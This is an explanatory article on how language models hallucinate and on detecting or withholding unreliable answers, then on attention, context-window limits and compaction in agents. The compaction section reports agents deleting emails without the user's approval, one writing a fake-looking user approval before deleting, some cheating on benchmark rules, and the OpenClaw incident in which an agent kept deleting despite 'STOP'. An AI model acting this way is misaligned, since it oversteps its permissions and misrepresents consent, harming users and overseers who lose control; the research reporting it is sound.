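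Newer commercial models also know more without guessing less, although their developers rarely publish their sizes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on version 1. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers increased from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, which cancelled out the gain in right answers and left the net score at about 43. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had a net score 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but also a hallucination rate 14 points higher.

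By contrast, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models on version 1 at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A change that large in how often a model guesses probably comes from post-training, though the benchmark can't confirm this. If the guessing rate stays constant, a model that knows more will make fewer false statements because there are fewer questions it can't answer.

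### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning helps most when a model has learned the relevant facts but might not use them. For example, higher effort sharply reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on the questions about pairs of scientists.

Raising the effort setting has a much smaller effect on AA-Omniscience scores, at least at the upper end of the range. Fable 5.2's accuracy is 77% at high effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at maximum, and its net score rises from 64 to 65 to 67. On version 1 of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting, according to Artificial Analysis. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since each model answers each question only once.

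Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high. The model guessed more at high effort, but the extra attempts may also have produced many right answers, so the rate alone doesn't show that high effort made the model less reliable.

A likely explanation is that reasoning cannot recover a fact the model never learned. It can only narrow down the options and make a guess seem better supported. Results on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, fit this explanation. In October 2026, with both models running at maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions and 58% of the knowledge questions right, while GPT-6 Astra got 78% and 50%.

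### The same question in a different form

All these scores come from asking each question in only one way. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested whether answers stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and varied the order of the options, the order of the worked examples, or the wording. For each benchmark they measured ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt led to different choices.

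On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the average scores hardly moved, but the individual answers did:

| Model | Accuracy on Med-HALT | Ambiguity on Med-HALT | Ambiguity on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% | 21.8% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 28.5% | 56.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 29.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% | 17.1% |

Each model's accuracy on Med-HALT varied little across the versions of the prompt, with a standard deviation well under one percentage point. Some answers went from right to wrong while a similar number went from wrong to right, so the total stayed nearly the same. The two Llama models have nearly equal accuracy, yet one changed its answer on about twice as many questions as the other.

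One question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B chose different answers depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A benchmark that includes the question only once could record the same error for both. A doctor who asked the base model twice might notice the disagreement, but asking the Instruct model again would seem to confirm the dangerous answer.

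Errors on TruthfulQA were mostly of this stable kind, which is consistent with the benchmark's focus on common misconceptions. On Med-HALT, many answers looked more like guesses. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a correct answer should count as reliable only if the model still gives it when the prompt changes. On these two benchmarks, accuracy was typically 25–30%, but models answered only 15–20% of questions both correctly and consistently.

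Letting a model look up passages in Wikipedia increased the share of consistently right answers. It also made some consistent errors inconsistent, because rewording a question could bring up different passages.

A question counts as ambiguous if even one version of the prompt produces a different choice, so an ambiguity of 50% doesn't mean that any single rewording changes half the answers. The figure can only rise as researchers try more versions. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, and they picked from fixed options instead of writing their own answers. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

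The study shows that a model's average accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change. Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% is reasonable for comparing it with other models, but it doesn't mean the model would get the same questions right if someone reworded them. Artificial Analysis now measures this directly with a test called AA-Symmetry, which checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are moved or reworded, and whether it responds properly when the question is negated.

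## Detecting unreliable answers and withholding them

If a model's answer changes when someone rewords the question, the answer is probably a guess. Software can use clues like this to decide which answers to show. In selective answering, the system gives each answer a confidence score, shows the answer if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This can work without changing the model.

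Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In this made-up example, a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before the system applies a threshold:

| Threshold | Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 660 | 140 | 17.5% | 40 |
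| 0.8 | 500 | 470 | 30 | 6% | 230 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes another 110 wrong answers, but also 190 right ones. The lower threshold scores better when the penalty for an error is 1, by 520 points to 440, but the higher threshold scores better when the penalty is 3, by 380 to 240.

Developers usually choose the threshold on a calibration set, which consists of questions with known answers. They take the most permissive threshold that keeps selective risk within their target. How many right answers this threshold withholds depends on how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. With perfect ranking (an AUROC of 1), a threshold could remove all 300 errors and no right answers. If the score were unrelated to correctness (an AUROC of 0.5), about 30% of the answers given would be wrong at any threshold.

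### Token probability and stated confidence

The score that requires the least extra computation uses the token probabilities that the model already produces. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216. Longer answers tend to have smaller products, so developers often use the geometric mean, here the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6. A low score can reflect uncertainty about the facts or only about the wording. For example, "Paris" may have a modest probability only because "It's Paris" is also likely. Developers can't get these probabilities from some commercial models.

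A user can ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a number. A related method is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and read off the probability of the token "True". Neither number is a reliable probability by itself. Terven and colleagues tried the second method with Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using confidence thresholds of 65% and 85% for answering. On average, the system answered 71% of the questions and got 35.7% of those wrong. After they rescaled the scores to match the model's actual accuracy on 500 other questions, the system answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong.

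### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested uses two answers. With more answers, a program must measure disagreement while ignoring differences in wording.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that works in three steps:

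1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The researchers used ten answers.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other.
3. A program computes the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of sampled answers with that meaning.

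One of their examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose it answers five times, and three answers mean G12C and two mean G12D:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673

The semantic entropy would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and ln 5, or 1.609, if they all had different meanings. A program that compared the exact text would also get 1.609 for five differently worded answers that all meant G12C.

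Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, it treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. For longer texts, a program must first split the text into separate claims and write a question for each. Sampling repeatedly also takes much more computation than reading token probabilities.

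### Probes

Probes of a model's hidden state can also flag wrong answers. They add very little computation, but the developer needs access to the model's internal activity and a set of answers labelled right or wrong.

Simple probes can detect hallucinations very well in tests. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached an AUROC of 0.952 with logistic regression in a controlled test on paired examples, using three models with about 7 billion weights. Removing a single direction from the hidden state reduced detection to chance. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, higher than methods based on repeated sampling.

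A detector can score well for a trivial reason, though. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a dataset that combines three writing tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when it had to turn structured data into text, and in about half of its responses on the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. Three published detectors that used the model's internal activity scored between 0.70 and 0.75, so they may have learned mainly to recognize the task.

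### Errors that a model repeats every time

A model that has learned a misconception usually gives the same wrong answer each time the question is repeated, so that answer can have zero semantic entropy, just like a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how self-consistent errors affect detection. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table shows the range of AUROC values across four open models and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ.

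| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy did best when the model's errors varied and worst when the model repeated the same error. Its performance can fall below 0.5, because an error repeated every time gets the most confident score possible, while some right answers vary a little and get a less confident score.

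Larger models made fewer errors of the varying type, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Agreement may therefore become less useful as models improve, since a larger share of the remaining errors will be repeated ones. The largest models tested had about 70 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in today's best models.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The method in the last row of the table therefore passes the first model's answer to another model and adds a probe of that model's hidden state.

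Repeated errors also limit how far a threshold can reduce risk. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). With entropy scores alone, they could not get selective risk down to 15% unless the system answered almost nothing. Adding a probe lowered the achievable risk. But on their hardest set of medical questions, adding a probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its risk targets.

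Ganesh and colleagues conclude that current techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". They ran four detectors on 16 models and three benchmarks, and compared the average detector scores of right and wrong answers, and of stable answers (those that stayed the same when the prompt changed) and unstable ones. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark. The difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only six, and for none of the four detectors on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable.

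That conclusion fits the detectors they tested, which all measure some form of uncertainty, but it is too strong for probes trained on labelled answers. Such probes still caught many repeated errors in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Averaging the scores also discards information that a detector could use on individual answers.

Conflicting sources, like misconceptions, can lead to confident errors. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave GPT-4o ten questions, each with two contradictory sources. A detector checked whether repeated answers agreed, whether they stayed the same under rephrasing, and whether their words appeared in the sources. It let through seven answers that the model should have withheld, because GPT-4o had picked one source and stuck to it. Instructing the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all seven, but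 also made it abstain on one of ten answerable questions. The test is tiny, but it shows why a developer might combine the two methods.

### Prompting a model to abstain

The simplest instruction is to say "I don't know" when uncertain, but responses to it vary widely between models. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. GPT-5-mini answered 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

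Their own prompt, I-CALM, combines a request for a confidence score, the points for each outcome, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. When the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess so they could count how many right answers it had withheld.

With I-CALM, the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. It still showed 81% of the answers it would have got right. A plain threshold on stated confidence did slightly better, with 32% of answers wrong when the model answered the same share of questions. I-CALM beat the plain threshold for the other two models, by less than a percentage point for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by almost six for Llama 3 8B.

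The stated points seem to make the model more cautious, but it doesn't seem to apply them as a rule. Under this scoring, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 70%, but only 64% of GPT-5-mini's answers were right, so it would have scored higher by abstaining every time. In a separate test, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have stopped nearly all answers, but selective risk stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced selective risk to 28.5%.

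In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) proposes a different prompt, Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model first lists the information it needs to answer the question, then rates its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1. If the average is at least 0.90, the model answers using the pieces it has accepted. Otherwise, it abstains. This takes three calls to the model instead of one.

On 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a prompt that let models abstain reduced wrong answers from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, averaged over 11 models. The 13.1% came from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which always gave an answer. With the prompt, the models answered 87.6% of the questions. They abstained on about 100 each, including roughly 69 that they had answered correctly without the prompt. On these figures, the prompt is worth using only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as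 much harm as a right answer does good.

The trade-off was much better on 300 short questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. Five models gave 13.8 percentage points fewer wrong answers and only 3.2 points fewer right ones. One likely reason is that TruthfulQA focuses on misconceptions, which a model may rate as confidently as facts.

### Training a model or a separate selector

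Terven and colleagues compared two ways of learning when to abstain. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B itself, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. They tested changes to this method in twelve training runs, but none of the changes consistently improved the results.

They found a possible reason in how the training computes its signal, which is by comparing the reward for each sampled response with the average reward for the others. A stricter threshold lowers the reward for every answer by the same amount. If all the samples are answers, that amount cancels out, so the model can learn from the threshold only when some of the samples are abstentions.

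The second approach left the model's answers unchanged and used a selector, a modified copy of the model trained to predict whether an answer is right. Its training data were 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 questions. On TriviaQA, coverage rose from 20.2% with the rescaled confidence score to 30.9% with the selector, and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

The next table converts the published rates to results per 1,000 questions. Rows for different question sets aren't comparable, because the questions and models differ.

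| Questions and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, GPT-5-mini, plain question | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| PopQA, GPT-5-mini, I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 |
| TruthfulQA, 11 models, step-by-step reasoning | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA, 11 models, Chain-of-Self-Questioning | 787 | 89 | 124 |
| Natural Questions, 5 models, step-by-step reasoning | 588 | 412 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, 5 models, Chain-of-Self-Questioning | 556 | 274 | 170 |
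| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B, rescaled confidence | 156 | 46 | 798 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B, learned selector | 264 | 45 | 691 |

The selector is the only method here that shows more right answers than its baseline, and it adds no wrong ones. But that baseline already withheld many answers. With the original confidence score, before rescaling, the system showed right answers to about 457 of every 1,000 questions, so the selector still withheld at least 190 of those right answers.

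### Whether a threshold works on other questions

The same threshold can lead to very different error rates. In Şenol's tests with a threshold of 0.90, 10.3% of the answers shown were wrong on TruthfulQA and 33.0% were wrong on Natural Questions. The two tests used different formats and numbers of models, so this is only a rough comparison.

Terven and colleagues tested the problem more directly by calibrating their selector on TriviaQA and using it unchanged on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. At a threshold of 85%, no more than about 15% of the answers shown should be wrong. The actual figure was 11.3% on TriviaQA but 33.8% on NQ-Open. Averaged over both thresholds, the selector scored worse on NQ-Open than a system that always abstained. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers that the automatic grading rejected because they were not on its list. After a partial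 review by hand, the selector still scored slightly worse than always abstaining, but the gap was too small to establish a real difference.

The selector still ranked many right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.852 on TriviaQA and 0.787 on NQ-Open, but its threshold was wrong for the new kind of question. A developer could keep the selector and choose a new threshold using labelled questions of that kind.

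Sometimes the ranking fails too. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a simple probe that scored 0.80 on RAGTruth but only 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Probes hold up better under smaller changes. In *HACK* (2025), probes trained with one style of prompt performed within 5% of their usual level on others. Tan and colleagues moved probes between SciQ and TriviaQA, which both have short factual questions, and still got 0.86 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Thresholds can carry over as well. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, and found that risk on another benchmark, FactScore, stayed broadly in line with the targets.

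Conformal risk control, a family of statistical methods, can give a formal guarantee for a threshold. One version uses a cautious upper estimate of selective risk instead of the rate observed on the calibration set. For example, if all 28 answers above a fixed threshold are right, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 10.1%. With 29 out of 29 right, it falls below 10%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most permissive one that seems to pass requires further care. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an earlier method of this type exceeds its target even though the new questions come from the same source as the calibration set.

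Guarantees of this kind generally assume that future questions resemble the calibration set. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) changed only the mix of question types, and a single threshold exceeded its risk limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds by topic and difficulty. On one science benchmark, this kept two of their three models within the limit in all 500 trials but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models abstained on every question, and the other still exceeded the limit for some groups.

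A system can also keep adjusting its threshold during use. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested this in 16 transfers between datasets, with a target error rate of 10%. Depending on how fast the threshold adjusted, 9 to 12 of the transfers missed the target, even though the measure counted every abstention as error-free. This method also requires someone to keep checking which answers were right.

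## Why context windows are finite and what happens when they fill

Confidence scores and thresholds can block a bad answer, but they can't restore a contract clause or an instruction that is no longer in the context window. A long enough session won't fit in the window, so some of its text has to be left out. The limit comes mainly from attention, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier text. Attention takes more computation and memory as the text gets longer, and it works reliably only at lengths similar to those in training.

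### Attention, step by step

Suppose the window contains "Either party must give 60 days' notice" and, much later, the unfinished sentence "The notice period is". To continue correctly, the model has to bring information about "60" to the position of the last token, "is". An attention head does this in four steps:

1. From each token's hidden state, the head computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query and key determine which tokens match, and the value holds the information to pass on.
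2. The head compares the current token's query q with the key k of every token so far, including its own. The score for each pair is (q · k)/√d. Here q · k means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and d is the length of each list.
3. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to one, using the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The model then adds the outcome to the current token's hidden state.

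If the score for "60" is 4 and the scores for ten other tokens are all 0, "60" gets a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 10), or about 85%.

The first token requires one comparison, the second requires two, and so on, so n tokens require n(n + 1)/2. That is 500,500 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000 tokens. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the comparisons, which is why people say that the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length.

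Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. All 5,120 heads compare the current token with the tokens before it, so attention takes more computation as the input grows. The rest of the computation for each token doesn't depend on input length, so attention is a small share of the total for short prompts. Attention takes roughly as much arithmetic as everything else once about 54,000 tokens come before the current one.

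### The memory that each token takes

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again for every new token. In Llama 3.1 70B, groups of eight heads share their keys and values, which leaves 8 sets per layer. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number usually takes 2 bytes. The memory for one token is therefore

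2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

This is about 0.33 MB for a token that might be four characters long. At the model's full window of 131,072 tokens, the total is 40 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes).

| Tokens | Comparisons per head | Memory for keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 34 million | 2.5 GiB |
| 32,768 | 537 million | 10 GiB |
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 40 GiB |
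| 1,048,576 | 550 billion | 320 GiB |

The last row shows how much memory this design would need for a window as large as those of the leading 2026 models. All the users of a server can share one copy of the model's weights, about 140 GB here, but each conversation needs its own keys and values. Ten conversations that fill the 131,072-token window need 400 GiB. If the heads did not share keys and values, those conversations would need eight times as much.

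### Position and trained length

"The tenant owes the landlord" and "The landlord owes the tenant" contain the same words in a different order, and the comparison in step 2 does not by itself account for order. The model therefore needs a position encoding, which adds information about each token's position.

Llama and many other models use rotary position encoding. It splits the 128 numbers in a query or key into 64 pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates that point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score reflects how far apart the two tokens are. The first pair turns about 57 degrees per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. With the original settings, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn.

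This helps explain why models fail on texts longer than those they trained on. If the training texts are 4,096 tokens long, the slowest pair never turns more than 27 degrees during training, but it turns 132 degrees between two tokens that are 20,000 apart. Training never adjusted the weights for such an angle, so the attention scores can be badly wrong and the output can become nonsense.

Developers have extended windows by changing the rotation and then training the model further. One method, position interpolation, divides every position by a constant. Dividing by 8 squeezes 32,768 positions into the range of the original 4,096, but makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Another method mainly slows down the pairs that already turn slowly. For Llama 3, Meta changed one constant in the formula from 10,000 to 500,000, so the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete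 a full turn. Meta then extended the largest Llama 3 model's window from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens of training text. After such training, a model may still use text within its window poorly.

### Designs that cost less

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. A common version, the sliding window, compares each token with a fixed number of the most recent tokens, such as 4,096. For an input of 1,048,576 tokens, this cuts the comparisons per head from about 550 billion to 4.3 billion, and the head stores keys and values for only the latest 4,096 tokens. But the head can't directly access a clause from 50,000 tokens ago. Information from that clause can still arrive indirectly, by moving forward a little in each layer, but some detail may be lost. Many models therefore combine sliding-window layers with layers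 that use full attention.

Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size, which the model updates as it reads. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* describes one such design in Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with a million-token window. Three of every four attention layers in Kimi K3 use the fixed-size memory. In an earlier experimental model, the same method cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster at a million tokens.

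A memory of fixed size can't keep every detail as a text gets longer, so the model has to overwrite some of what it has read. If it overwrites the number of days in a notice period, a linear layer can't recover it. The remaining full-attention layers can still look it up, but the number of comparisons they make grows with the square of the text's length. These designs reduce the computation that long windows need, but the windows are still limited.

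### What systems do when the window fills

Agents can fill even a large context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) notes that runs on some programming and research benchmarks average several hundred thousand tokens each.

The crudest response to a full context window is to stop. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that mini-swe-agent crashes when the window overflows. SWE-agent can instead keep the first and most recent tool results and drop those in between.

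Most popular agents use compaction instead, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). The software asks a model to summarize the whole history, then starts a new window from the summary. *CTXAgent* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code clears old tool outputs before summarizing, and that OpenAI's Codex keeps the most recent user messages up to a limit.

| Approach | What the model can still use | What can go wrong |
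|---|---|---|
| Drop old text | Recent text, sometimes also the beginning | Everything in the dropped part is gone |
| Clear old tool results | The messages and a record of which tools ran | The model may need to run a tool again |
| Compact | A summary | The summary omits a detail or an instruction |
| Keep notes | Whatever the model wrote down | A fact seemed unimportant at the time |
| Search earlier text | The original wording | The model doesn't know what to search for |

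When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it combined the last two approaches in Codex. OpenAI explained that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed, and that repeated summaries compress the same material further. Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, and search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from those notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

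Searching the original text avoids the loss of detail, but only if the model runs the search. A model that is trying to fix a bug for the second time has a clear reason to look up the first attempt. But if a summary has dropped the rule "never edit the billing folder", nothing in the window would prompt the model to look for it.

### What summaries keep and lose

Salle and colleagues tested how much compaction affects an agent's work. They ran one coding agent, OpenCode, on three benchmarks in which agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs, or train small language models. They triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, so some runs compacted more than 15 times and others once or twice.

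The compaction threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. More frequent compaction alone doesn't explain the lower score, since GPT-5.4's performance didn't drop even in runs with 16 or more compactions.

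No other method beat an ordinary summary written by the model itself. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could read later made little difference for the two newer models and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score to about 0.24. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries did not clearly lower Opus's score, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The experiment used only three papers and two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed small effects.

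Salle and colleagues argue that these benchmarks make compaction look better than it is. The goal never changes, and the agent's work stays on disk, so it can reread that work after each summary. But rules about how to work usually exist only in the conversation. The program-rebuilding task had three such rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints to persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

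Averaged over all compactions, the summaries were missing 0.51 of the three rules for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

The pattern was similar in 44 real coding sessions between users and Claude Code. The summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a requested feature from half-finished code, but it can't infer from the code that the user wanted to approve each change.

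### How an agent loses an instruction to wait

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what can happen next. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and had access to a test inbox of 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. One session went like this:

1. The user asked the agent to go through the inbox and suggest what to delete, but told it not to act until the user said so.
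2. The agent read emails and suggested deletions without deleting anything.
3. The context passed 100,000 tokens, and the software compacted it. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and left out the instruction to wait.
4. A scripted user message told the agent to continue.
5. The agent deleted ten emails.

The summary misstated a request for suggestions as a deletion task, which is a faithfulness error. The agent then followed the summary, so its last step was reasonable given what was in the new context window.

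In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of them (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept the instruction. These percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent sessions, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued from each one five times.

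Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool. Keeping the rule in the context window therefore helps but doesn't ensure that the model obeys it.

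Wang and colleagues also placed 15 different rules in long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks, and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. That is far below the 81% in the real coding sessions, but the conditions were very different. Most of the summarizers here were small open models, and the researchers built many of the long histories by joining separate conversations, with the rule stated once at the start. GPT-5.4-mini retained between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the type of session.

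Rules survived compaction more often when the user stated them near the end, repeated them, or called them important. Shorter histories also helped. In the tool-use sessions, retention reached about 90% when compaction happened at 10,000 tokens, though compacting that early would mean doing it much more often.

A separate list of rules worked far better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and added any lasting instruction to the list, and the software attached the list to every summary. The list retained 90–95% of the rules. On questions with two possible actions, where guessing would score 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes an agent with a related safeguard, in which the software reinserts the agent's standing rules and to-do list after each compaction.

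### The OpenClaw case

Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox test on a real report. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email and calendar, had started deleting her email (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

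Her screenshots show the agent running commands to delete old messages while she tells it to stop, first with "Do not do that" and finally with "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to rush to the computer it was running on. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she called it a "rookie mistake".

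Yue's posts and screenshots are good evidence that the agent ignored her instructions. The cause is less certain because it rests on her own diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed some. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that her explanation is plausible but can't confirm it. It's also unclear how many emails she lost, since the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly "attempted to delete" emails.

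OpenClaw already had a note-keeping safeguard. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the software prompts the agent to write lasting notes to files shortly before compaction. This protects an instruction only if the agent writes it down. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that Yue had given her rule only in the chat, whereas text in the agent's memory file would have survived. Afterwards, the agent said it would add her request as a permanent rule.

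A permanent rule still relies on the model to follow it. A stronger protection is to let the agent read email but not delete it, or to have the email software ask the user before each deletion. Neither depends on what a summary contains. In Wang and colleagues' test, and apparently in Yue's setup, the agent could delete email with no check outside the model.

### Shorter context and longer tasks

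Keeping the context short can also make ordinary work less reliable. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) measured how success falls as a task requires more steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At 99% per step, an agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

Mittal tested nine models on synthetic tasks with 2 to 32 steps, such as keeping track of account balances or applying a series of edits to a word. For these tasks, the same operations reached the model in three ways:

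| Condition | What the model received | Change in the odds of success per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | × 0.64 |
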